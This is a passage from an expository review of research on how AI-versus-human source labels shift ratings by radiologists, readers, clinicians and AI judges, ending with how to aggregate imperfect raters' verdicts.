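| Difference in rating | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Human label compared with AI label | +0.53 (p = 0.001) | +0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Wrong advice compared with right advice | −1.00 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 (p = 0.002) |

Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. Gaube and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human over machine judgement that the machine's accuracy does not justify. They found no significant effect among the other doctors.

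The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses of the radiologists or the other doctors, but wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under both labels. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI apparently did not make them resist its advice.

The wording of the questions may explain this. Two of the four asked how much the doctor trusted the source and whether she would consult it again. If radiologists had rated CHEST-AI one point lower on those two questions and no lower on the two about the advice, the average would have dropped by half a point, even if they thought as well of the advice as the radiologists who believed it was Dr. Johnson's.

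The evidence that only radiologists penalised the AI is also weaker than it looks. The other doctors also tended to give lower ratings under the AI label, and if the two groups were equally biased, a gap as large as the one between them (0.53 versus 0.22) would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The result for diagnoses is uncertain too, because the confidence interval for radiologists includes the possibility that one label doubles the odds of a correct diagnosis.

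### A second experiment without wrong advice

Two years later, the researchers showed the same X-rays and labels to 223 doctors in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). This time all the advice was correct, and half of it came with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the X-ray. The AI label raised ratings of the advice by only 0.03 points (p = 0.77), and the researchers write in their discussion that they found no convincing evidence of a preference in either direction. In the abstract, however, they write that doctors rated AI advice higher than human advice, which their results do not support.

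The AI label did seem to help in other ways. Doctors had about twice the odds of reaching the correct diagnosis when they thought advice without arrows came from an AI. Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses, by 0.32 points out of 7. But all the advice was right, so a doctor could be correct just by agreeing with it. The experiment can't show whether the AI label improves doctors' judgement or makes them accept any advice.

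To find out why the ratings had changed, the researchers compared the most similar cases from the two experiments, those with correct advice and no arrows.

| | 2021 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in other cases | 2 of 8 | None |
| Average rating, AI label | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Average rating, human label | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Ratings of Dr. Johnson's advice were almost the same in both experiments, while ratings of CHEST-AI's advice were lower in the experiment where it made mistakes. Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive a human's errors more easily than a machine's. A radiologist who noticed an obvious mistake by CHEST-AI might then give its correct advice a lower rating too.

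This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different doctors. Those in the second averaged about ten years' experience, compared with six in the first, and had two more years to get used to AI, although the researchers found no difference in attitudes to AI that could explain the result. The 2021 data could provide a better test because the cases came in random order. If the explanation is right, a first mistake should have lowered ratings of CHEST-AI more than ratings of Dr. Johnson.

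If they did, no single number can describe how the label affects the radiologists' ratings. Experts who check a real AI system will see some of its mistakes, so the 2021 experiment is probably closer to their situation.

### Literary style

A diagnosis is at least partly a question of fact, but raters of literary style have little to check their impressions against. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment based on *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of Queneau's styles, then showed pairs of versions to 556 readers, who chose the one that better matched the style.

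Readers chose GPT-4's version over Queneau's 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. GPT-4's share was therefore 13.7 percentage points higher with swapped labels than with true ones. Compared with the unlabelled result, the true labels lowered its share by 7.5 points, and the swapped labels, which put Queneau's name on GPT-4's text, raised it by 6.2 points.

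The human label credited Queneau and his translator, which weakens the experiment because readers may have responded to a well-known author and not just to a human one. The researchers tried plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on AI judges.

Readers may rely on a label less when they can check the text themselves. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter *e*, which GPT-4 used nine times in its version. When GPT-4's version carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 readers chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it carried the true label. These numbers are small, but readers did not appear to excuse the broken rule when they thought a human had broken it. Readers also took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them, perhaps because they read less when they had a label.

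### The average effect

The largest summary of this research, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers consumers. It combines 440 effects from 76,142 people in experiments over two decades. On average, people responded less favourably to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of −0.21 means that AI scores about 0.3 points lower. A randomly chosen rating for the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating for the AI about 56% of the time.

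The results vary so much that this average is a poor guide to any one situation. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. People responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a physical body, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business. Their responses have become less negative over time, and judgements of AI's competence have been close to neutral in the most recent years. Effects were smaller in more realistic experiments.

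Part of the variation may come from what people rate. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had written it (d of about 0.27 for each), but the label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no higher than advice attributed to an AI alone. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, another meta-analysis, reports small negative effects on people's perceptions and emotions, and a moderate one on the knowledge and meaning they find in a work.

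An AI label can also have a positive effect. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people making sports-related assessments were slightly more confident after receiving information labeled as AI's than after receiving the same kind of information labeled as an expert's.

### A null result for short fiction

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 when readers saw a human author's name, 4.52 when they saw Claude's name, and 4.37 when they saw no author. The differences were not statistically significant.

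The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically estimated 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more. This doesn't show that imagining more work increased their enjoyment, because they may have assumed that a story they liked had taken a long time, just as the Swedish clinicians may have assumed that good advice came from an expert. The label mattered more to readers with a low opinion of AI, who were less willing to recommend a story attributed to Claude.

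The experiment was too small to rule out an ordinary label effect. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, which includes the consumer average of 0.21. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on a series of larger experiments in which thousands of people rated poems and stories by ChatGPT. They gave lower ratings when they believed a machine was the author, and changing the style, tone or characters did not consistently reduce this penalty.

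### How far the average applies to experts

A hospital can't predict from these averages how its radiologists will behave. The consumer meta-analysis covers many kinds of response to AI, and rating finished work is only one of them. Experts can also judge the work better than consumers can, which should make them rely less on the label, but they may care more about whether a machine can do their job.

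The direct evidence from experts is thin and inconsistent. The radiologists' half-point penalty in 2021 was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the consumer average, but it had disappeared in 2023. In *Human or machine?*, people who scored and corrected translations gave an average of 12.35 out of 15 to those labeled as AI and 13.67 to those labeled as human (d = 0.65). They also made more corrections to the translations labeled as AI. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, medical students rated practice questions as less relevant and less well worded if the label named ChatGPT. These differences were statistically significant but small, with every average between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7.

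An organisation that needs to know its own experts' label effect will probably have to measure it.

### When a label effect is an error

Giving raters the same work under different labels can show that a label changed a rating, but the change is not necessarily a mistake. A source label can be evidence about the work, although *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* argues that it supplies only a category. If doctors' letters have usually been better than an AI's, a rater who can't fully judge a letter has some reason to expect it to be better when it is labeled as a doctor's.

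Suppose a rater would give a letter an 8 but knows that her impressions are unreliable. Her best estimate lies somewhere between what she observed and what letters from that source usually deserve:

**estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × source average**

The weight w is the variance of true quality among letters from that source, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her error. If the standard deviations are 2 points for quality and 1.3 points for error, w is 4 ÷ 5.69, or about 0.7.

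Suppose AI letters average 5 and doctors' letters average 7. If the letter is labelled "AI", her estimate is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. If it is labelled "doctor", her estimate is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7. She rates the same letter 0.6 points lower when it has the AI label, even though she has made no mistake.

This defence works only if she has the averages right for the current AI and this kind of letter. AI models improve quickly, and her averages may come from an older one. If AI letters now average 7 as well, she should estimate 7.7 under both labels. In some experiments, raters marked down the better source. Sun's readers trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' when the labels were the same, so a reader who knew this would have adjusted in the AI's favour.

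The adjustment must also be the right size, which is (1 − w) times the gap between the two averages. If the radiologists in the 2021 experiment gave 70% weight to their own reading (w = 0.7), a difference of 0.53 would make sense only if they expected AI advice to be about 1.8 points worse than a colleague's. Yet they took only one point off for wrong advice, and they had read that both sources performed as well as experts. They may have doubted this claim about the AI, but they would have had to doubt it strongly to expect a 1.8-point gap.

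Raters who judge well should need the label less. If the rater of the discharge letter gave her own impression a weight of 0.9, she would take off 0.2 points instead of 0.6. If labels worked only as evidence, we would expect smaller effects among experts, but the 2021 estimate was larger for radiologists than for other doctors. The experiment on medical advice fits the defence better. The label affected how members of the public rated the advice's reliability, which they can't easily check, but not how they rated its clarity, which they can judge for themselves.

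The record must also add information beyond what she has already checked. Suppose AI letters have a low average because they often contain wrong doses. If she has verified every dose in this letter, that average is no longer a good reason to mark the letter down.

Even a well-founded adjustment for the label can spoil an evaluation. A doctor deciding whether to send a letter wants the best estimate of its quality, but a hospital checking whether the AI has caught up with human writers needs ratings based only on the letters themselves. Suppose every rater would now give both AI and human letters an 8 on the text alone. If the raters still adjust for the old averages, the hospital will record 7.1 for the AI letters and 7.7 for the human ones, and wrongly conclude that the AI is behind.

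A panel makes this problem worse. If nine raters independently form an impression of 8, their combined impression should get about 95% of the weight, and the old record justifies a gap of only 0.09 points between the labels. But if each rater adjusts for the record before reporting a score, the gap stays at 0.6, because the hospital has in effect counted the same record nine times. It would do better to collect unadjusted scores and adjust for the record once, at the end.

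Some label effects arise because raters care who made the work, not because they use the label to estimate hidden quality. Someone who looks for meaning in a painting may care whether a person meant anything by it, and can learn that directly from the label. Others may not share this standard, and it would be out of place in a rating of whether a discharge letter has the right dose.

### AI judges and labels

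Developers increasingly use language models as judges, partly because models cost less than experts. A model has no career to protect, so we might hope it would ignore AI labels. Haverals and Martin gave their literary task to 13 AI models as well as human readers.

| How often judges chose GPT-4's version | Human readers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
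| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between true and swapped labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The label effect was 2.5 times as large among the AI judges as among the human readers, and every model showed a larger effect than the humans did. The effect was about as large with plain labels, so Queneau's fame can't explain it. In a second experiment, the researchers paired Queneau's versions with texts from 14 AI models and used the same models as judges. When only the labels changed, the judges reversed their choice in about a third of cases. They also changed their reasons. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version under the true labels, but called them excessive when the labels were swapped.

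These are older models, but more recent ones respond to labels too. Sun and colleagues gave their health answers to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight rated answers as more trustworthy under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Both teams suggest that models may learn this bias from human writing and from training on human preferences, but neither tested this.

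AI judges can also favour an AI label if it refers to themselves. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then scored these selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no stories, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style. Judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and about 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Compared with scores given without labels, the "own" label raised ratings and the "other model" label lowered them.

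*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, November 2026) tested a more realistic label, the statement of AI use that machine learning conferences now require from authors. AI models also help review papers for these conferences. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to one such conference and changed only this statement. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

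| What the statement says AI did | Change in average rating compared with "no AI", lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Helped with the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helped with the research | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Ran the research as an agent, with authors checking each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 |

None of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings to papers described as AI-assisted. Three did so when the statement was that an AI agent had run the research, and all six did so when it was that AI had done everything. That last statement was also the only one about AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the paper, so the reviewers may have reacted partly to this.

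A small change in rating can determine whether a paper is accepted. Researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. They then added a statement to one accepted paper disclosing that an agent had run the research. The AI reviewers that significantly penalized this disclosure were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to reject the paper than when they reviewed it a second time without the disclosure.

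Doubting experiments that an AI ran could be reasonable, for the same reason that it can be reasonable to consider a source's record. Leysen and colleagues reply that these doubts should lead a reviewer to examine the code and data, whereas the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking either. The lower ratings also give authors a reason to understate what AI did. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement about AI use but consider withholding it from the AI reviewer.

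## Professional self-image and the judgement of machines

A radiologist may be rating a diagnostic AI that could take over part of her job, so her score could depend on how she sees herself as well as on how good the AI is. Psychologists raised this possibility long before modern AI, when simple formulas began to match or outperform clinicians.

### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, someone puts the evidence into a formula or table. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a comparison of the two from 1928. The sociologist Burgess studied 3,000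 offenders on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime, were favourable for each one. Three prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. By his count the experts won only one, and that win later turned out to result from a statistical error. He was still cautious about generalising. In a passage that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he pointed out that almost all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis.

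Later, much broader studies found much the same result. Of the 136 that Grove and Meehl summarise, 64 clearly favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts. In most of them, the experts had all the formula's information and more. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

Many clinicians were unhappy with Meehl's book, and most professionals went on using their own judgement. Grove and Meehl answer the objections they heard most often, including these:

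| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| We use both methods | When they disagree about whether to admit an applicant, someone has to choose |
| Statistics describe groups, but my patient is unique | A patient considering surgery would still want to know how often it works |
| A formula treats people as objects | A doctor can choose a drug on the statistics and still be kind to the patient |
| The studies don't apply to me | If one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be one of them needs a record to prove it |

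The most interesting objection is that a clinician sometimes has relevant information that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone should overrule the formula here. Grove and Meehl agree, but they doubt that clinicians' reasons for overruling a formula are usually this good.

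Grove and Meehl's argument is arithmetical. Suppose a formula is right about 75 of 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, and a clinician overrules it for 20 of them. If she is right about 12 of the 20, the formula would have been right about the other 8, so her total is 75 − 8 + 12 = 79. Clinicians who were right in more than half of the cases they overruled would therefore beat the formula, and clinicians rarely beat formulas. Some of their decisions could still be broken-leg cases, in which they knew a decisive fact that the formula lacked, while in many others they weighed the same facts inconsistently. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of decision.

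Only one of these objections is clearly about self-image. Grove and Meehl describe clinicians who think the studies don't apply to them as showing "considerable professional narcissism". The other objections could be right or wrong whatever the motive behind them. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself, and in a later address he credited clinicians with other abilities, though not in prediction. For decades, the evidence that experts resisted formulas out of pride was mostly anecdotes like these.

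### Four possible motives

"Self-image" could refer to several motives, and they predict different things.

| Motive | What it predicts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating one's own accuracy | The expert marks down any answer that contradicts hers, whoever gave it | Her confidence exceeds her accuracy, and experts with a larger gap ignore more good advice |
| Defending professional standing | She marks AI down most on the tasks that define her profession | The AI label costs more points on a diagnosis than on an appointment letter, especially among experts who feel AI threatens their status |
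| Fear of replacement | She marks AI down more when it could do her job without her | Ratings of the same output fall when researchers describe the AI as a substitute instead of an assistant |
| Concern for how colleagues see her | Her rating depends on who will see it | She rates the same output lower when she has to sign the rating |

Overrating oneself is the only one of the four that doesn't require hostility to machines. A doctor who trusts herself too much will judge a colleague's answer as harshly as an AI's, so swapping the labels on the answers would not change her ratings. Experts can also worry about their standing without fearing replacement, or the reverse. A senior surgeon may be sure of her job but dislike a machine that makes her skill look ordinary, while a junior radiologist may care little about prestige but a lot about having work in ten years.

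### National security professionals who ignored advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Participants answered four questions, saw advice and could then revise their answers. They estimated the weight of a person in a photograph. They also estimated the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Everyone saw the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

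Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave it little weight whatever source they thought it had, less than the roughly 30% that people typically give to advice. This fits the idea that the professionals overrated their own judgement. It doesn't fit the other three motives well, because those predict that professionals would discount advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm.

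The professionals seem to have lost accuracy by ignoring good advice, as Logg and colleagues conclude. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's when the advice was labelled as human, but less accurate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

The evidence for that loss of accuracy is weak because it comes from only three events. Accuracy here is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline. The advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. If one event had gone the other way, the comparison between the groups might have been quite different.

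We also don't know whether these professionals were overconfident. A single forecast can't show this, since a general who gives himself a 70% chance of victory and loses may just have been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers about 2,000 national security officials, describes the usual solution of checking calibration over many forecasts, but Logg and colleagues asked too few questions to do that.

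In another of their experiments, members of the public chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. They trusted the algorithm about equally in both versions, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. A researcher who compares a machine only with the rater's own judgement could therefore mistake self-regard for algorithm aversion.

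More direct evidence about overrating oneself comes from non-experts. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then used the AI's advice less well, perhaps because they now felt superior to it. Among experts, Martin similarly found that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI.

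Knowing a subject can also make people less willing to follow a simple rule. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which people picked the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better on average by following it every time.

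### When ignoring advice makes sense

Experienced people may also discount advice because they know more than the adviser. If an expert and an adviser make unrelated errors and neither leans in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

**weight = (expert's typical error)² ÷ [(expert's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]**

If the expert and the adviser are equally accurate, the right weight for the advice is 0.5. If the expert's errors are typically half as large as the adviser's, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. An expert who moves only a fifth of the way towards the advice may therefore look stubborn while giving it the right weight.

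This could explain some of what Logg and colleagues saw, since national security professionals may know things about sanctions that the public doesn't. But such knowledge should have improved their forecasts, which were no more accurate than the public's even when both groups received advice labelled as human. Better information also can't explain why anyone would ignore advice about a stranger's weight. The main test combines all four questions, so it doesn't show whether the professionals discounted advice more on the subjects they knew.

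The argument that experts have better information is stronger in medicine. The emergency physicians in Alur and colleagues' test knew something about their patients that the risk score left out, and the Danish doctors had already read part of the history that their AI used. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which a doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system for intensive care. A later version of the system outperformed doctors at predicting which patients would survive their hospital stay. Doctors had good reason to distrust the first version, but they would have been wrong to distrust the later one as much.

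An expert can also have useful information but combine it badly. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine separate ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists therefore had reason to be confident in their observations, but not in their overall ratings.

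### Threats to status and to work

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians between 2017 and 2019 on whether AI threatens doctors. Everyone read about Sherlock, an invented AI whose treatment recommendations match those of renowned cancer specialists 90% of the time. The researchers then measured the fear that doctors will lose their status as experts (a threat to *recognition*) and the fear that they will lose control over decisions and patient care (a threat to *capabilities*).

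People who felt either threat were more resistant to Sherlock, meaning that they did not want it to change how they worked. Resistance had a correlation of 0.53 with the threat to capabilities and 0.38 with the threat to recognition. When the researchers analysed both threats together, only the threat to capabilities still predicted resistance. The threat to recognition seemed to matter indirectly, by making people feel less competent or less unique. That feeling had a correlation of 0.49 with resistance, although the abstract describes the link as negative.

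Some of these correlations may come from the wording. One statement about capabilities is that doctors may have less control over medical decisions, and one about resistance is that the respondent does not want Sherlock to change how she makes clinical decisions. Someone who agrees with both may be expressing the same opinion twice. Another statement about capabilities is that doctors may become less able to treat their patients well. A doctor who fears that is worried about her patients, so it seems wrong to count this as defending her self-image.

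In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) studied 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany and found no significant link between how much good they expected from AI and how threatened they felt by it (p = 0.11). The estimate leaned slightly towards less threat among those who expected more good, so a weak link remains possible. Most participants expected faster and more accurate diagnoses, but some still felt threatened. Persuading doctors that an AI works may therefore do little to reassure them about their own role.

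Students felt considerably more threatened by AI than clinicians did (d = 0.69), though the two groups had almost identical expectations of what it would do for medical practice. Jussupow and colleagues also found more threat and more resistance among students. These findings fit fear of replacement better than the idea that experts mainly defend their standing, since senior doctors have more standing to lose, while students have their whole careers ahead of them and have yet to develop skills that a machine might lack. If ratings follow the same pattern, feeling threatened would affect the ratings of trainees more than those of the experienced clinicians whom developers like to hire.

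Feeling threatened may also matter less than how useful people expect the tool to be. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service about generative AI. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to use it, with standardised coefficients of −0.20 for threats to their capabilities and −0.16 for threats to their sense of self. The coefficient for expected usefulness was 0.67 to 0.69. But people who dislike AI may also be more ready to believe it is useless, so the threat coefficients could understate the role of threat.

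### What colleagues think of doctors who use AI

Doctors have some reason to worry about how using AI affects their reputation. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, showed 276 clinicians at a US hospital system a description of a physician who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was always the same, but the physician's use of AI varied.

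| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The drop of more than two points for relying on AI is about 1.5 standard deviations, several times the penalty that Gaube and colleagues' radiologists gave to advice labelled as coming from AI. Yet the clinicians who gave lower ratings for relying on AI also rated it moderately useful for making accurate assessments. They apparently thought that AI could help with a decision but that a good doctor wouldn't need it.

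Part of the penalty may be reasonable, because a physician who lets a chatbot decide gives her colleagues less evidence of her own skill, even if the decision is right. A whole point off for checking a decision is harder to justify, since most people would regard checking as careful. About 4,000 clinicians received the invitation, and those who chose to answer may have had stronger views than the rest.

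These clinicians rated a colleague, not the AI's work, but their answers suggest how reputation could affect an evaluation of AI. A doctor who expects colleagues to think less of anyone who depends on AI may be reluctant to sign a high rating of its work. Testing this would require comparing signed ratings with anonymous ones, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

### Writers who preferred the AI's version

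Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, studied how experts react when they learn they preferred a machine's work. They asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to imitate the styles of well-known authors in short passages. AI models did the same task. The writers then judged pairs of passages, none of them their own, without knowing which ones humans had written.

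When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the human version won 82.7% of the pairs. The researchers then trained a model on each author's books, and the AI version won 62% of the pairs. So the writers were willing to choose AI prose when nothing in the text gave it away. They may have preferred the human versions earlier because the writing was better, or partly because they disliked prose that they recognised as an AI's.

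Some weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them pairs of texts in which they, or someone judging their work, had chosen the AI's. One said, "you want to always be picking the person". Others doubted that they could still recognise good writing, and one went back to their own work to look for something a machine couldn't imitate. Several said that the value of writing lies more in the process, the intention or the human experience behind it than in how well it reads.

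That last reaction suggests how self-image could affect ratings. An expert who learns that a machine has met her standard may change the standard. She might do this to protect her self-image, or the experience might have taught her what she valued all along. If the writers had ranked their criteria before learning which texts a machine had written, researchers could have seen whether the rankings changed afterwards.

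The interviews can't show that self-image influenced the writers' choices, because the writers had made those choices weeks earlier, without knowing the source. The interviewer also asked directly how the discovery affected their sense of themselves as people who recognise good writing, so it isn't surprising that many talked about their identity.

### From attitudes to ratings

To know whether self-image distorts ratings, we need to measure both in the same people. These studies mostly measure one or the other.

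| Study | Attitudes measured | Judgements measured |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Not threat or status | How far people followed advice |
| Jussupow and colleagues | Threat and resistance | None |
| Moldt and colleagues | Threat and expectations | Views of invented AI-supported decisions, from a separate group of clinicians |
| Pye and colleagues | Threat and intention to use AI | None |
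| Yang and colleagues | Usefulness of AI | Ratings of an invented colleague |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | Reactions after learning the source | Blind choices between texts |

None of these researchers measured how threatened experts felt and then had the same experts rate a machine's work. Threat could be strongly linked to resistance but only weakly linked to ratings. Suppose threat affects ratings only by making people resistant, and resistance has a correlation of 0.3 with ratings, which is a guess. With Jussupow and colleagues' figure of 0.53, the correlation between threat and ratings would be 0.53 × 0.3, or about 0.16. Researchers would need about 300 raters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

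People's attitudes can also be a poor guide to what they do. The Greek teachers thought less of an AI's ability than a colleague's, yet stayed closer to the AI's harsh grade than to a colleague's. Rejecting an expert's ratings just because she says AI worries her would be a mistake.

### Experts who want the machine to succeed

Self-image can also make experts more lenient. A doctor who helped to build an AI, or who has a reputation for promoting it, may be slow to notice its errors. This effect should be strongest when a bad result would embarrass the rater.

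The evidence that a professional stake in AI makes experts lenient judges of it is even weaker. In Jussupow and colleagues' survey, students who expected AI to enhance their role were less resistant to it, but resistance is an attitude, not a judgement of AI outputs. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's prescription renewals worked for Doctronic, so they had a possible reason to be lenient. No outside physicians reviewed the same renewals for comparison, so it is unclear whether they were.

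Researchers can also have a stake in the result. Supporters of formulas used to count a tie between a formula and the experts as a win for the formula, reasoning that formulas are usually cheaper. Under that rule, formulas would win 128 of the 136 studies and lose 8, instead of winning 64, tying 64 and losing 8. The rule is defensible for a hospital choosing what to buy, but it would greatly exaggerate how often formulas are more accurate. Grove and Meehl report the ties separately, so readers can decide how to count them.

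## Estimating the right answer from several imperfect raters

Most raters have at least one of the problems described so far, so a hospital that wants to know whether an AI's letters are correct will usually ask several doctors. Combining their verdicts into one is called *aggregation*, and its simplest form is a majority vote.

### Majority vote

The French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, needs three conditions:

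- each case has two possible answers, one of which is right
- every rater is right more than half the time
- the raters err independently, so one rater's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely

If the raters are also equally accurate, the majority is right more often than any one rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine 90%.

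Voting reduces accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. If nine raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that a majority can be almost certain to choose the wrong option when the theorem's conditions fail. Good doctors could each be right less than half the time on one kind of letter, such as letters about a drug whose recommended dose has recently changed.

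Even when all three conditions hold, the majority can be less accurate than the best rater. Suppose a specialist judges 90% of letters correctly and two generalists each judge 60% correctly.

| Who is right | Probability | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% | Right |
| The specialist and one generalist | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% | Right |
| Both generalists but not the specialist | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% | Right |
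| The specialist alone | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% | Wrong |
| One generalist alone, or nobody | 6.4% | Wrong |

The majority is right 79.2% of the time, but the hospital would do better to ask only the specialist. Her verdict differs from the majority's only when both generalists disagree with her, which happens with 18% of letters. She is right on about four-fifths of those letters.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

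Odds show how much each vote should count. Suppose a letter is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone rates it, and then the specialist approves it and both generalists reject it. The specialist is nine times as likely to approve a good letter as a bad one (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Each generalist is 1.5 times as likely to reject a bad letter as a good one (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The odds that the letter is good are therefore 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1.

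Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of votes. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

**w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Each rater's weight is the *log-odds* of that rater being right. The specialist's weight is 2.20 and each generalist's is 0.41. The two generalists' combined weight is only 0.81, so the specialist prevails. Six generalists could outvote her, but only if they all agreed.

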